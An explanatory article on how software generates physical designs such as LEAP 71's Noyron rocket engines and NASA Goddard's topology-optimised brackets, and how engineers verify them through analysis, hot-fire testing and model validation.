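# AI-designed rocket engines and other hardware: how machines generate physical designs and how engineers can verify them

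## What a rocket engine must do and what it means to verify one

A generated design is a physical design whose detailed shape comes from software working from stated requirements, rather than from a person's drawing. Rocket engines, brackets, antennas and computer chips have all been designed this way. The software, or generator, may follow written rules, search thousands of candidate shapes, or run a trained model. Some of the resulting designs look conventional, but part of the appeal is that others look like nothing an engineer would draw. Crill and Siegler (2025), in *NASA Astrophysics Division Workshop Summary Report*, record that specialists who met in March 2025 expected AI tools to find "novel solutions beyond traditional engineering intuition".

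An engineer's intuition is also a safety check. An experienced engineer who feels that a wall in a drawing is too thin is often right, but that intuition is less reliable when the shape is unlike anything the engineer has seen. If software produces an engine that no engineer would have drawn, what would justify trusting it? Rocket engines are a good case for this question because they run close to the limits of their materials and because space agencies have long had an established process for approving new engines for flight.

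### The thrust chamber

A liquid-propellant engine burns a fuel with an oxidiser and throws the hot gas out backwards. This happens in the thrust chamber, which consists of an injector, a combustion chamber and a nozzle. Pumps, valves and pipes supply the fuel and oxidiser.

The injector sits at the closed end of the chamber and sprays the two propellants through many small passages so that they mix and burn evenly. Small errors in the injector can cause serious damage. A badly mixed patch can send a streak of hot gas down the wall, and combustion that synchronizes with pressure waves in the chamber can wreck an engine in well under a second.

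The combustion chamber comes next. It must be wide enough to hold the injector and long enough for the propellants to finish burning, as the Aircraft Engine Historical Society's *U.S. Manned Rocket Propulsion Evolution* explains. Its walls then narrow to a throat, where the gas reaches the speed of sound, and widen again into the nozzle. Because the gas has reached the speed of sound, it speeds up as the passage widens and its pressure falls, whereas water in a widening pipe would slow down.

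The thrust is

F = ṁvₑ + (pₑ − pₐ)Aₑ

where ṁ is the mass of gas leaving each second, vₑ its speed at the nozzle exit, pₑ its pressure there, pₐ the pressure of the outside air and Aₑ the area of the exit. A longer and wider nozzle raises the exit speed but lowers the exit pressure. For any given outside pressure, the best nozzle is the one whose exhaust leaves at exactly that pressure.

The gas in the chamber is typically hotter than 3,000 °C, far above the melting point of the copper and nickel alloys that engineers use for the wall. Engineers usually protect the wall with regenerative cooling, in which one of the propellants flows through channels inside the wall and carries heat away before burning. A thin wall passes heat to the coolant quickly but must still hold back the pressure. Narrow channels make the coolant flow faster and pick up more heat, but they require more pumping power.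 Heating is most intense around the throat, where a blocked channel can destroy the wall within seconds.

### Bell and aerospike

Almost every rocket engine has a bell-shaped nozzle. Early nozzles were cones, and a bell does much the same job but is shorter and lighter. Its weakness follows from the thrust equation. The bell's shape fixes the exit pressure, but the outside pressure falls as the rocket climbs, so the two match at only one altitude. *A Spectral Solver to Capture Unsteady Dynamics in the Aerospike Nozzle Wake* (Pyle and Jacobs, 2025) attributes the losses below that altitude to shock waves in the exhaust, and the losses above it to gas that spreads sideways and wastes thrust.

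In an aerospike, the exhaust expands along the outside of a central spike instead of inside a bell. The gas comes from a ring or row of small chambers and has metal on one side and open air on the other. Low in the atmosphere, the dense air presses the exhaust against the spike, which raises the pressure on the metal and so the thrust, according to *Altitude Compensation*. As the air thins, the exhaust spreads outwards by itself, and at the design pressure it forms a straight column much like a bell's. Most of the gain over a bell therefore comes at or below the design altitude.

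In theory this looks like a clear improvement, and engineers have known about it since the 1960s. *X-33 Linear Aerospike Engine* recounts that NASA considered an aerospike for the Space Shuttle but rejected it in 1969, partly because of "perceived technical risk". That abstract dates from shortly before the planned flight of the X-33, an experimental spaceplane meant to demonstrate the idea in flight. NASA cancelled the X-33 in 2001, before it had flown. The flight mattered because the aerospike's advantages come from adapting to changing air pressure, which makes them hard to confirm on an open-air test stand, where the pressure is essentially constant.

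The spike also has drawbacks. It sits in the hot gas, so it needs its own cooling. At low altitude, the wake behind it can oscillate, which shakes the nozzle and may disturb the vehicle's flight. Pyle and Jacobs credit that finding to experiments by Mueller and colleagues.

### Printing the wall and its channels

Many of the new engine designs depend on laser powder bed fusion, a form of 3D printing. A blade spreads a layer of metal powder, usually a few hundredths of a millimetre deep, over a plate. A laser melts the powder in the shape of the part's cross-section at that height, and the metal solidifies onto the layer below. The plate drops by one layer and the cycle repeats, thousands of times for a large part. The process is slow. A ten-laser machine took 289 hours to print a metre-tall aerospike from the Dubai company LEAP 71, according to Aspire Space (2026), the launch company that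 plans to fly it.

In return, the process can make internal shapes that cutting tools can't. A drill or milling cutter needs a path to the place it cuts, and it has none to a channel that curves around a throat, splits in two and changes width along the way. Manufacturers traditionally mill open grooves into the outside of an inner wall and then close them with a second layer of metal. A printer forms a channel by having the laser skip that region. Someone has to remove the loose powder afterwards, and steep overhangs can sag, which limits the shapes a printer can make. But complexity adds little to the cost. *Liquid nitrogen pre-cooling system for ELT instruments utilizing additively manufactured heat exchangers* (2026), a paper on coolers for telescope instruments, reports fewer manufacturing steps and "extremely complicated geometries" even for very small production runs.

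Printing can also remove joints. Manufacturers normally build the injector, chamber and nozzle separately and then bolt or weld them together, and a seal that fails at one of those joints can destroy the engine. Tech Briefs describes a NASA project to make the whole thrust chamber in one piece for that reason. But inspectors can't look into channels that a cutter couldn't reach, and printed metal has its own defects, such as pores.

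### From requirements to flight

Verification means gathering evidence that a design or part meets its stated requirements. NASA's *Product Verification*, a chapter of the agency's systems engineering handbook, lists four methods. Analysis predicts behaviour by calculation and simulation. Inspection means examining the item or its drawings and records. Demonstration shows that the item does its job, with little measurement. Testing means running the item under controlled conditions and collecting detailed data, and NASA calls this the most resource-intensive of the four.

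Verifying an engine follows a fairly standard order. Engineers first set requirements for thrust, burn time, propellants and maximum mass. They then start with analysis because there is no hardware yet. NASA accepts similarity to a "heritage product" as one form of analysis, in which engineers argue that a new part is close enough to a proven one. They largely can't make that argument for a generated design with an unfamiliar shape.

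Then people review the drawings. They check dimensions, materials and tolerances, and ask the designer why a feature is there. A generated design may be a computer model with no designer who can explain its features.

Development tests follow, including the first hot-fire tests, in which the engine burns propellants on a fixed stand. Engineers run these tests to learn, so they may change the hardware between firings. The cautious RS-25 programme did a lot of this testing. Four RS-25 engines power each Space Launch System, NASA's Moon rocket. The design comes from the Space Shuttle, and the manufacturer, Aerojet Rocketdyne (now part of L3Harris), set out to build new engines more cheaply, partly with printed components. By NASA's count, the development programme took 25 firings in four series, totalling a little over three hours. Engineers tested a printed pogo accumulator (a device that damps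 pressure surges in the propellant supply), a combustion chamber bonded by a new method, and printed valves and ducts. They also ran the engine at 113% of the original Shuttle power level, above the 111% needed for flight. Europe works in a similar way, and ESA's *Prometheus reusable rocket engine fires up at improved test bench* reports firings that tested a new way of producing the combustion chamber.

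Qualification begins once the design has stopped changing, and consists of tests that show the design is fit for its use. The tests are usually harsher than service, because a test under nominal conditions cannot reveal whether a design is close to failure. The RS-25 programme calls this step certification testing. A first series of 12 firings ran from February to June 2023. *Initial RS-25 Certification Campaign of 12 hot-fire tests complete* (24/7 Space News, 2023) reports that these firings lasted up to 720 seconds, whereas an RS-25 burns for about 500 seconds on a launch. A second series of 12 ended in April 2024 and supplied data for the final design certification review. According to NASA, the programme director said that the team had taken the engines "to the extreme limits of operation".

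An acceptance test checks only whether a particular unit of an already qualified design has a manufacturing fault. NASA therefore qualifies a design once but tests every engine it intends to fly. The first of the new RS-25s, No. 20001, ran for 500 seconds on 20 June 2025, the length of a real launch burn, according to NASA. "It's an acceptance test where we're characterizing that engine's performance," the programme director told NASASpaceflight, in *L3Harris testing brand new RS-25 engines for future Artemis launches* (2025). The manufacturer, L3Harris (2025), took the same firing to show that it had also replicated the RS-25's "performance and reliability". A single firing can show performance but not reliability, since an engine that fails one time in ten would still get through it nine times out of ten. The case for reliability has to rest on the earlier series and on the Shuttle engine's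 long record. These firings are continuing, and NASA ran engine No. 10001 on 18 November 2026, according to Black (2026), in *NASA Conducts Latest RS-25 Engine Test in Support of Future Artemis Missions*.

The first new flight engine reached the test stand only after 49 development and certification firings, even though it was an updated version of an engine that had flown for three decades. Because it will carry astronauts, it needed more testing than a small engine for an uncrewed rocket would. Still, the 49 firings are a useful comparison for claims about engines that have fired once or twice.

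Under NASA's rules, one round of verification and qualification covers any number of units as long as the design does not change. This condition suits new designs that are rare and expensive, and it matters more for software that generates designs than it did for human designers. Software that can produce a new engine in minutes changes the design each time. On a plain reading of the rules, each version needs the full programme again, so making design cheaper does not make qualification cheaper.

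### Checking the engine and checking the model

The 2023 certification firings are a clear example of verification. The engine had to run for a 500-second launch, and in the firings an engine of the flight design ran for up to 720 seconds.

Model validation compares a simulation with measurements to find how far engineers can trust its predictions for a given use. (NASA's handbook also uses "validation" for checking whether a finished product does what the customer needed.) For example, most earlier simulations of aerospikes assumed a steady flow, so they could not reproduce the oscillating wake, however finely they resolved the gas. Pyle and Jacobs wrote a solver that follows the flow through time and used it to extract the frequencies at which the pressure on the nozzle pulses. They also cite work by Verma and colleagues, who found a clear main frequency in the pressure on a spike's walls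 and base. To validate the solver, an engineer would run it for a nozzle that someone has measured, at the same pressure ratio, and compare the simulated and measured frequencies.

If they agree, the engineer may use the solver to predict pulsing on similar nozzles. The agreement would not validate its predictions of the heat reaching the spike. It would also not cover three-dimensional effects in the flow, because Pyle and Jacobs computed their cases in two dimensions. Validation always has a limited range, and a generator that searches for new shapes is likely to go outside it.

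### Three kinds of unfamiliarity

People who call a machine-made design "alien" or a "black box" may mean that its shape is unusual, that nobody can inspect the process that generated it, or that nobody can explain how the finished object works. A design can have one of these properties without the others, and each requires different checks.

The aerospike is unusual only in its shape. Its physics is in the textbooks, and LEAP 71's version comes from engineering rules that people wrote, but engineers lack experience with the shape. Models they validated on bell nozzles may not hold for a spike, and it may fail in ways that bells never did, as happened with the oscillating wake. Engineers therefore need to validate the models again on the spike and test it where it differs most from a bell.

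An opaque design process can produce an ordinary-looking part. *RocketAgent* (2026) describes an engineering agent, a language model that plans design work and runs engineering software to carry it out, which designs thrust chambers. In one case, its search found no workable cooling layout at the point of greatest performance, so it moved to a mixture richer in fuel, as people had authorised in advance. The design record lets a reader follow those steps, but no one can tell from the billions of numbers that make up a language model why it made one choice and not another. Reviewing the agent is therefore of limited use, so someone has to check the design itself against every requirement, using tools the agent does not control. They also have to ask whether the written requirements left out something a human designer would have taken for granted.

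The hardest object to verify is one that works for reasons nobody can explain. This is rare in rocket engines, but it has happened in electronics, where an evolutionary search in the 1990s produced a circuit that could tell two tones apart although its maker could not fully explain how. Engineers can still test such an object, but each test yields data only for particular conditions, such as one temperature and pressure. They normally rely on their understanding of the mechanism to predict what happens between those points and to know which conditions matter. Without that understanding, they have to vary everything they can think of, including things that ought to make no difference, and use the object only in conditions where they have seen it work.

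## Engines generated from written engineering rules: LEAP 71's Noyron

Unlike that unexplained circuit, a design from rule-based software follows reasoning that people have written into code step by step. The best-known example in rocketry is Noyron, which generated LEAP 71's metre-tall aerospike. Josefine Lissner, an aerospace engineer and Noyron's principal architect, founded LEAP 71 in 2023 with Lin Kayser, a software entrepreneur. The company calls Noyron a "Large Computational Engineering Model". Kayser says it consists of algorithms, physics and rules, so it is not a large language model despite the similar name.

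### From a specification to an engine

An engineer using Noyron enters specifications such as the thrust, propellants, chamber pressure, wall material and printer, and the program calculates a shape without the engineer drawing anything. According to the trade site 3Printr, Noyron combines expert knowledge, rules of physics and thermodynamics, and manufacturing specifications. For an engine, the physics would include the equation for heat flow through a wall, and the expert knowledge might include a decision to split each cooling channel in two where the chamber widens. The manufacturing specifications would include the thinnest wall a given printer can make.

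In *Computational Engineering today, AI Engineering tomorrow*, Kayser (2023) explains how engineers write such a program. They first divide the machine's function into blocks of code and decide what information passes between them, then write the code for the geometry. One block might size the throat and pass its diameter to another that lays out the cooling channels. If a customer asks for more thrust, the program enlarges the throat and adjusts the channels to suit it.

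Conventional design software can do some of this. In parametric CAD, an engineer draws a part once and leaves its dimensions as variables. Engineers also link CAD models to thermal software, so Kayser goes too far when he rejects the comparison in Fast Company Middle East's *This AI can think like an engineer* by saying "you can't put a thermal model in parametric CAD". But a program can change the whole arrangement of a part as well as its dimensions. LEAP 71 generates both bell-nozzle and aerospike engines from shared code, and Lissner calls them "different phenotypes of the same computational DNA" in a company release on Zawya.

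Noyron produces the shape, manufacturing files, instructions for finishing the printed part and a prediction of how it will perform, according to Fast Company Middle East. The prediction helps with verification because, if the results of a firing differ from it, engineers learn that a rule is wrong even when the engine survives.

### Building the shape from voxels

Noyron builds its shapes with PicoGK, a geometry kernel, which is the part of design software that stores and combines shapes. LEAP 71 releases PicoGK as open-source code and describes it as a thin layer on top of OpenVDB, an open library that film studios also use for smoke and clouds.

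PicoGK represents an object by dividing a box around it into tiny cubes called voxels. For an engine, a box 20 cm wide, 20 cm deep and 40 cm tall contains 16 billion voxels a tenth of a millimetre across, so OpenVDB saves memory by storing detail only near surfaces. Conventional CAD stores an object as a set of curved surfaces and has to calculate the line where each pair meets, which can fail when thousands of channels cross and merge. With voxels, the software only has to determine whether each small region is metal or empty.

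An implicit shape is a convenient way to make that decision. It is a formula that gives a number for every point in space. In the convention that lecture notes from Princeton University use, the number is negative inside the object, zero on its surface and positive outside. For a sphere of radius r, the formula is

f(x, y, z) = x² + y² + z² − r²

A cooling channel is almost as simple. An engineer defines a curve for its centre line, and the formula is the distance from a point to that curve, minus the channel's radius, which can vary along the curve. To cut the channel out of a wall, the software takes the larger of f(wall) and −f(channel) at each point. The result is negative only at points inside the wall and outside the channel, where the printer should leave metal.

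The software then converts the voxels into a mesh of triangles or a stack of slices for the printer. In version 1.5.0, LEAP 71 added the ability to attach a value such as temperature to each region, so that a program could read simulation results back and adjust the shape. The release notes for that version also record a fault in which one operation produced meshes with holes. A correct engineering rule can therefore still lead to a faulty part, so someone has to check the geometry software as well as the physics.

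### Sizing a 20 kN engine

LEAP 71 has fired two methane engines with a thrust of 20 kilonewtons (kN), roughly the weight of two tonnes. One had a bell nozzle and the other was an aerospike with a chamber pressure of 50 bar, according to 3D Printing Industry's *LEAP 71 Tests AI-Generated 20 kN Methalox Rocket Engines*. A textbook calculation for a bell engine can start from that thrust and pressure. All the other inputs below are illustrative assumptions, and Noyron's formulas are not public.

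The first quantity is the flow of propellant. Specific impulse, Isp, measures how much thrust an engine gets from the propellant it burns, and its unit is the second. With an assumed Isp of 290 s, and g₀ for standard gravity, the flow is

ṁ = F / (Isp · g₀) = 20,000 / (290 × 9.81) ≈ 7.0 kg/s

The throat area depends on the thrust coefficient, C_F, which is the thrust divided by the product of chamber pressure and throat area. With an assumed C_F of 1.5,

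A = F / (C_F · P_c) = 20,000 / (1.5 × 5,000,000) ≈ 0.0027 m²

or about 27 cm², which makes the throat 5.8 cm across.

A well-written program would now apply a further rule to check whether the two round numbers, which each looked reasonable, are compatible. Pressure times throat area, divided by mass flow, gives a speed that depends mainly on the propellants and how completely they burn. Here it is about 1,900 m/s, but methane and oxygen can reach only about 1,850 m/s at this pressure, even with perfect combustion. At 93% of that limit, Isp falls to about 263 s and the engine needs 7.7 kg/s of propellant. With the same throat and only 7.0 kg/s, it would fall about 9% short of its intended thrust.

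Cooling comes next. Suppose that each square metre of wall at the throat receives 30 megawatts. That is 3 kilowatts per square centimetre, or about one electric kettle for every patch the size of a fingernail. The temperature difference across the wall is

ΔT = q · t / k

where q is the heat flux, t the wall thickness and k the conductivity of the metal. For 1 mm of copper alloy with a conductivity of 300 W/(m·K), the difference is 100 °C. For the nickel alloy Inconel 718, at about 20 W/(m·K), it would be 1,500 °C, which is above the alloy's melting point. In reality, less heat enters as the surface gets hotter, but the wall would fail first. Changing the material therefore forces other changes, such as a thinner wall or a protective film of fuel along it.

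Suppose the hot face of a copper wall may reach 500 °C, which puts the face touching the coolant at 400 °C. If the methane there is at 0 °C, the channels must carry away 30,000,000 / 400 = 75,000 watts per square metre of wall for each degree of difference between the wall and the methane. This is the heat transfer coefficient.

The channels have to reach that figure with the fuel available. At 3.2 parts of oxygen to one of methane, 1.8 kg/s of the flow is methane. If the channels and the ribs between them are each 1 mm wide, about 90 channels fit around the throat, and each carries about 20 grams per second. If the channels are 3 mm deep, the methane, which is a dense gas by this point, moves at roughly 100 m/s. A standard formula for pipe flow then gives a heat-transfer coefficient of about 35,000. The ribs act as cooling fins and raise the effective figure to about 80,000.

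This is enough, but by only 7%, and the usual formulas for throat heating can be wrong by much more. A designer could make the channels shallower. Halving their cross-section doubles the coolant's speed, which improves heat transfer by about 70% but at least quadruples the pressure lost to friction. Narrower channels are also harder to clear of powder. A program can run through hundreds of such trade-offs along the length of the engine and make the channels narrow at the throat and wider elsewhere.

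Methane makes this harder because its density changes greatly with temperature and pressure. Lissner told 3D Printing Industry that Noyron's predictions for methane therefore "need to be spot on". Mistakes can also arise when results pass from one calculation to the next. *RocketAgent* lists standard programs for combustion chemistry, nozzle shape and heat transfer, and cautions that their results can be combined only if the units and assumptions match.

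### The claim of "no human intervention"

LEAP 71 says Noyron designs engines "without human intervention", and PC Gamer's *This 20,000HP AI-generated rocket engine took just two weeks to design* repeated the phrase. Read narrowly, the phrase means that nobody edits the shape after someone enters the specification. Kayser told 3D ADEPT Media (2026) that "no manual redesign is needed" once Noyron has finished. That claim is plausible for a program of this kind, but the evidence is the company's own account.

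People did much of the design work before the program ran, and they revise the rules when a test goes badly. The claim that Noyron designs engines without human intervention is therefore wrong if it means that no engineers were involved. The University of Sheffield announced that the first engine was designed "autonomously without human intervention", but the same announcement says that the university's team gave Lissner practical feedback while LEAP 71 was developing the code, and credits the team's guidance for the engine working first time. Nikon SLM Solutions' *LEAP 71 announces successful manufacturing validation of massive rocket engine component* (2025), about the injector head of a much larger engine, repeats the claim and then quotes a Nikon manager who says that the printer company worked with LEAP 71 on "incorporating essential manufacturing parameters into their Noyron system".

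The speed claims are also hard to compare because they measure different things. The Nikon release gives "a matter of hours" for a complete large engine, and "seconds or minutes" for Noyron's designs in general. PC Gamer gives two weeks for the first engine, which LEAP 71 fired in June 2024. For the two methane engines, 3D Printing Industry gives less than three weeks from initial specification to ignition, including printing. The shortest figures are probably computing time, and are unsurprising for code that evaluates formulas. *AeroProp-X* (2026), which describes an open-source nozzle design tool, reports well under a second for a complete nozzle shape.

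None of these figures includes the time people spent writing the rules. Kayser began working on this approach in 2015 at an earlier company, Hyperganic, which showed a computationally designed rocket engine years before LEAP 71 existed. A fair comparison with a human design team would spread the time spent writing the rules over every engine produced from them. The comparison could still favour Noyron by a wide margin if it produces many engines, but by much less if it produces only a few.

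### Tribal and computational knowledge

Kayser told 3D ADEPT Media that Noyron does not work like ChatGPT. He said that ChatGPT is a statistical model that can give different answers to the same question, whereas Noyron is deterministic, so the same input always gives the same engine.

Kayser (2024), in *On Tribal Knowledge, LLMs and Computational Knowledge in Engineering*, contrasts tribal knowledge with computational knowledge. Tribal knowledge comes from examples, and the people who have it often can't say why it is true. Computational knowledge consists of explicit rules from which new answers can be derived. In his example, someone who has never seen a giraffe and judges by familiar animals might doubt that giraffes exist and find a winged horse more believable. Someone who knows how mammals are built would accept the giraffe but reject the winged horse, because it has six limbs and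 mammals have four. Kayser argues that language models have only tribal knowledge, and that this is a poor basis for engineering, where the rules are known but examples are scarce.

The argument is somewhat persuasive for rocket engines. Nobody has a large collection of successful aerospikes to train a model on, but the equations for heat and gas flow apply to aerospike nozzles as well as bell nozzles. However, the essay's claim that language models cannot reason now looks outdated. Engineering agents like the one in *RocketAgent* also run physics software, so their designs can be based on explicit equations too.

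Determinism also distinguishes Noyron less than Kayser suggests. A trained network gives repeatable answers too if its operators fix its settings and turn off random sampling, and a deterministic program with a wrong rule produces the same bad engine every time. Noyron's more important advantage is that engineers can read its rules.

An encoded system guarantees only that its answers follow from its rules, so Kayser overstates when he writes that it "guarantees a valid answer for every question". He himself mentions Newton's mechanics, which Einstein's theory later extended. Newton's equations work well for a car but badly for a particle near the speed of light, and nothing in the equations shows where they stop working.

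He also suspects that engineers' generous safety factors make up for badly organised knowledge. That may be partly true, but safety factors also protect against flaws in the metal and mistakes in the rules, and writing the rules in code removes neither. The cooling example above had a calculated margin of 7%, and few engineers would be comfortable with that even if the code were clearly written.

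### Whether to call it AI

LEAP 71 uses the label "AI" selectively. Its publicity describes Noyron as "the first AI that builds machines", while Kayser distances it from the kind of AI that most people now have in mind. The trade press is also divided. Fabbaloo's *Noyron Computational Engineering Produces Record-Scale 3D Printed Rocket Engine* (2026) calls it a "generative design tool", while 3D Printing Industry (2026) contrasts it with generative AI.

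There is historical precedent for calling Noyron AI. In the 1980s, AI researchers built expert systems, which applied rules that programmers had collected from human specialists. One of them, XCON, worked out which components belonged in each customer's computer order. Noyron does something comparable for a harder task, and designing an engine would count as intelligent work if a person did it. But a spreadsheet also applies human rules to new inputs, and few people would call it AI. In 2026, most readers will also take "AI-designed" to mean that a machine learned to design engines from data, so "expert system" would be a more accurate label.

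Fast Company Middle East reports Kayser as saying that Noyron uses machine learning, and adds that it "fine-tunes itself" after each test. This conflicts with his description of a system built from rules. The journalist may have misunderstood, or LEAP 71 may use test data to adjust constants in its formulas, as engineers have always done. The difference matters to a reviewer because a constant fitted to data is reliable only in conditions similar to those of the data. Any such update also limits the promise of determinism, since the same specification may give a different engine afterward. LEAP 71 allows for this by giving each part an identifier that records the model version as well as the inputs.

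In 2023 Kayser suggested training a language model on engineering code, so that it could write new rules for people to read and correct. There is no public sign that LEAP 71 has since built a language model into Noyron. Kayser contrasted Noyron with ChatGPT in February 2026, and the company's partnership announcement that May still described a deterministic system. LEAP 71 could use a language model to write rules without making Noyron less deterministic. Reviewers would then have more reason to read the code closely, because an engineer might have approved a rule without working it out.

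### Checking rules instead of drawings

Written rules solve one of the problems that generated designs cause in a drawing review. If a reviewer asks why a wall is 2 mm thick, an engineer at LEAP 71 can trace the number to a line of code. Kayser claims more, telling 3D ADEPT Media that in a computational model "every decision must be justified". But the program will run even if a programmer typed "2 mm" because it looked right, so someone still has to ask for the reason and judge whether it is good.

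Engineers can also test rules one at a time before printing any metal. For example, they can check that the throat calculation returns 27 cm² for a thrust of 20 kN, a pressure of 50 bar and a coefficient of 1.5. After a failure, Kayser wants engineers to correct the rules rather than the individual design, so that every later engine benefits. But a new rule may spoil designs that used to work, and a mistaken one will affect every engine that depends on it. Software teams handle this by rerunning old cases after each change and looking for differences. The same method would work here, although comparing computer models can't show whether a changed engine would still survive a firing.

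Mostly, only LEAP 71 can do these checks. In its 2024 overview of its public code, the company says that much of its work is proprietary. The overview lists PicoGK, libraries for shapes and lattices, and examples that build a heat exchanger and a rover wheel, but no rocket engine. The company has kept publishing, and NuGet, a site that distributes software packages, lists PicoGK 2.4.0 and several early packages called Chondrite from November 2026. Chondrite gives digital objects permanent identities, which could help trace a part back to its inputs, but it does not reveal how Noyron chooses a wall thickness. Customers such as The Exploration Company, which has licensed the rocket version of Noyron, may see more.

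Unlike Noyron, AeroProp-X has code that anyone can run, and its paper lists what the model omits: real-gas effects, the time reactions take, film cooling and regenerative cooling. AeroProp-X does far less than Noyron, and nobody could build a working engine from its output alone, but a reviewer can see from that list what still needs checking. LEAP 71 could publish a similar list for Noyron, with the thrusts, pressures, propellants and materials for which it has checked each rule, without releasing the code.

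Such a list would matter most where LEAP 71 applies its rules to new conditions. The company sensibly varies its test engines to find the limits of Noyron's physics. Lissner told 3D Printing Industry that Noyron now produces kerosene engines that work the first time, but that it can't quite do this yet with methane. The kerosene engines she cited ranged from 1.5 to 7.5 kN, and LEAP 71 is now planning engines of 200 and 2,000 kN.

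Some rules extend easily to that size. At the same chamber pressure, a 2,000 kN engine needs a hundred times the throat area of a 20 kN engine, and therefore ten times the throat diameter. Combustion is less predictable, because pressure waves travelling from side to side in a chamber ten times as wide have about a tenth of the frequency, and may reinforce the burning in a way they never did in the small engine. A rule that spaced the injector's holes correctly at 20 kN could produce a dangerous pattern at 2,000 kN, and the code would run without an error message. The large engines will also need turbopumps, and Kayser says their seals, metal fatigue and startup behaviour "demand practical testing".

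## Shapes found by search: topology optimisation and evolved designs

For Noyron, engineers write rules for each feature of an engine. With a search method, they specify only a goal and some limits, such as the stiffest bracket that weighs no more than 200 grams, and the software keeps changing the shape until it finds no further improvement. There is then no rule to explain why a strut runs where it does, though engineers can often work out the reason afterwards from the physics.

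Two kinds of search have produced hardware that flew. Topology optimisation calculates where in a given space to put material. Evolutionary search starts from random designs, then combines and alters the best of them over many generations.

### How topology optimisation works

Suppose an engineer wants the stiffest bracket that fits in a given box and fills only 30% of it with metal. The software divides the box into small cells and gives each one a density x between 0 (empty) and 1 (solid). At the start, every cell might have a density of 0.3.

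The software then calculates how far this bracket would bend, using finite element analysis, the standard way to simulate a structure. Each cell behaves like a small elastic block that shares its corners with its neighbours. The problem is to

minimise UᵀKU, subject to KU = F and Σxᵢvᵢ ≤ V

Here F lists the forces on the corners, U lists how far the corners move, and K, the stiffness matrix, combines the stiffness of all the cells. The volume of cell i is vᵢ, and V is the volume of metal allowed. The compliance, UᵀKU, is the sum of force times movement over the whole part. For a single spring of stiffness k it equals F²/k, so a small compliance means a stiff part.

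No workshop can make a cell of half-dense aluminium, so the method needs a way to push cells towards full or empty. The usual way is a penalty rule:

E = xᵖE₀

E is the stiffness of the cell's material, E₀ is that of solid metal, and p is usually 3. A cell with a density of 0.5 uses half the metal but keeps only 0.5³, or an eighth, of the stiffness. Two such cells side by side contain as much metal as one solid cell but together are only a quarter as stiff. The software therefore gets a stiffer part by filling one and emptying the other.

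For each cell, the software calculates how much the compliance would fall if the cell became slightly denser. The fall per unit of added density is pxᵖ⁻¹uᵀk₀u, where u is the movement of the cell's corners and k₀ is the stiffness matrix of a solid cell. The software then moves metal from cells that hardly deform to cells that stretch or squash a lot, keeping the total at the limit. This changes the path of the load, so the software solves KU = F again and repeats the cycle until the shape settles.

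McClelland (2022), in *Generative Design and Digital Manufacturing*, calls this method SIMP (solid isotropic material with penalisation). A newer alternative, the level set method, moves the boundary of the shape instead of changing densities, and McClelland rates its results as generally better and easier to manufacture. Neither method is certain to find the best possible shape, because a search can stop at a design that no small change improves, even though a very different one would be stiffer. The result also depends on the size of the cells, since smaller cells allow more and thinner struts.

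The results resemble bone because living bone follows a similar rule. It thickens where it carries load and thins where it doesn't, as the surgeon Julius Wolff described in the nineteenth century. In both cases material gathers into struts along the lines of greatest tension and compression. Design software then fits a smooth surface over the blocky cells, which adds to the likeness. Unlike bone, which adapts to whatever loads it meets during life, topology optimisation accounts only for the loads it is given.

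### NASA's evolved structures

Ryan McClelland, an engineer at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, calls the parts he makes this way "evolved structures". The name is a little misleading, because the commercial software he uses, Autodesk Fusion 360, relies mainly on topology optimisation rather than evolutionary search.

The engineer first models the surfaces that must exist, such as the metal around each bolt hole, and the spaces that must stay empty, such as the path of a light beam or room for a tool. The engineer then specifies the loads, the material, a target mass and the manufacturing method. The software fills in the structure between the fixed surfaces, and a milling machine or 3D printer makes the part from the resulting model.

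McClelland's best-documented example is a bracket for EXCITE, a telescope that hangs from a high-altitude balloon and studies hot, giant planets around other stars. The bracket holds a 1.35 kg assembly with a small steering mirror. The bracket's target mass was 0.2 kg, and it had to survive the jolt of the parachute opening, specified as 10 g vertically and 3 g sideways. Its lowest natural frequency had to exceed 100 Hz so that the instrument's coolers would not make it resonate. *The EXoplanet Climate Infrared TElescope (EXCITE)* (Rehm, Altermatt and colleagues, 2026) gives the coolers' drive frequencies as 45 and 47 Hz.

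A designer and a stress analyst spent two days on the bracket and produced four versions. The first, two flat plates joined by ribs, was too heavy. They cut pockets into it, then adjusted the pockets for stiffness. The fourth version was a very different shape that met the requirements but was hard to make by milling or printing. With the software, one engineer spent about half an hour entering the requirements, and the computation took about an hour. *Generative AI for Overall Mission Effectiveness at the Habitable Worlds Observatory* (Shabram, McClelland and colleagues, 2024) describes what seems to be the same comparison and reports 31 iterations for the software.

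McClelland reports 740 Hz per kilogram for the milled design and 885 for the printed one, against 240 for the engineers' third version. Peak stress was seven to nine times lower. These differences are large, but they come from one bracket and one pair of engineers, and McClelland developed the process he was testing. He also left the fourth human version out of the stiffness comparison because it was so hard to manufacture. That is reasonable in practice, but the fourth version was the only human design that met the requirements.

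The claim of a tenfold cut in development time and cost is believable for the design work, where four person-days became half an hour of a person's time, but not for the whole job. In slides from NASA (2023), entering the requirements takes about an hour, the search takes an hour and fabrication takes between a day and three weeks, so fabrication now accounts for most of the remaining time.

Claims about weight savings vary more. NASA reports savings of up to two-thirds compared with traditional components, whereas Shabram and colleagues put the usual saving from topology optimisation at 15–20%. The difference probably depends on what the new part replaces. A bracket that an engineer drew quickly, with flat plates and plenty of spare metal, can be lightened much more than a spacecraft structure that specialists have already trimmed.

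### What the bracket tests showed

Goddard had four versions of the bracket made, two milled from aluminium and two printed from different aluminium alloys. Engineers vibration-tested three of them, and each one's lowest natural frequency was within 3% of the prediction. This is good evidence that ordinary finite element analysis works on these odd shapes, at least for stiffness.

The strength predictions were much worse. The brackets generally failed at loads more than 200% above the predicted ones, and the milled bracket was clearly stronger than the printed ones, although the analysis had predicted the opposite. Small local errors average out in a natural frequency, which depends on the whole part, but they matter more for strength because failure starts at one point. McClelland attributes the underestimate to taking the highest stress at any single point of the model, usually beside a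 bolt. McClelland's *Evolved Structures Guide for GSFC Applications* gives an example where the stress is 232.5 megapascals (MPa) at the edge of a bolt hole and 83 MPa one cell away. The guide lets engineers use the lower figure because the model treats the bolt as perfectly rigid, which exaggerates the peak.

The errors were on the safe side for these brackets. The wrong ranking is more worrying, because an engineer who chose the printed version for its strength would have chosen wrongly. McClelland suggests that the cause was the data for the printed alloys, which came from manufacturers' data sheets.

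Most evolved structures don't need 3D printing. Only one of the applications McClelland had completed by 2022 needed it, a titanium mount about 60 cm long. The guide recommends milling where possible because a milled part in a familiar alloy is the easiest to qualify for flight, as engineers don't have to prove the material as well as the shape.

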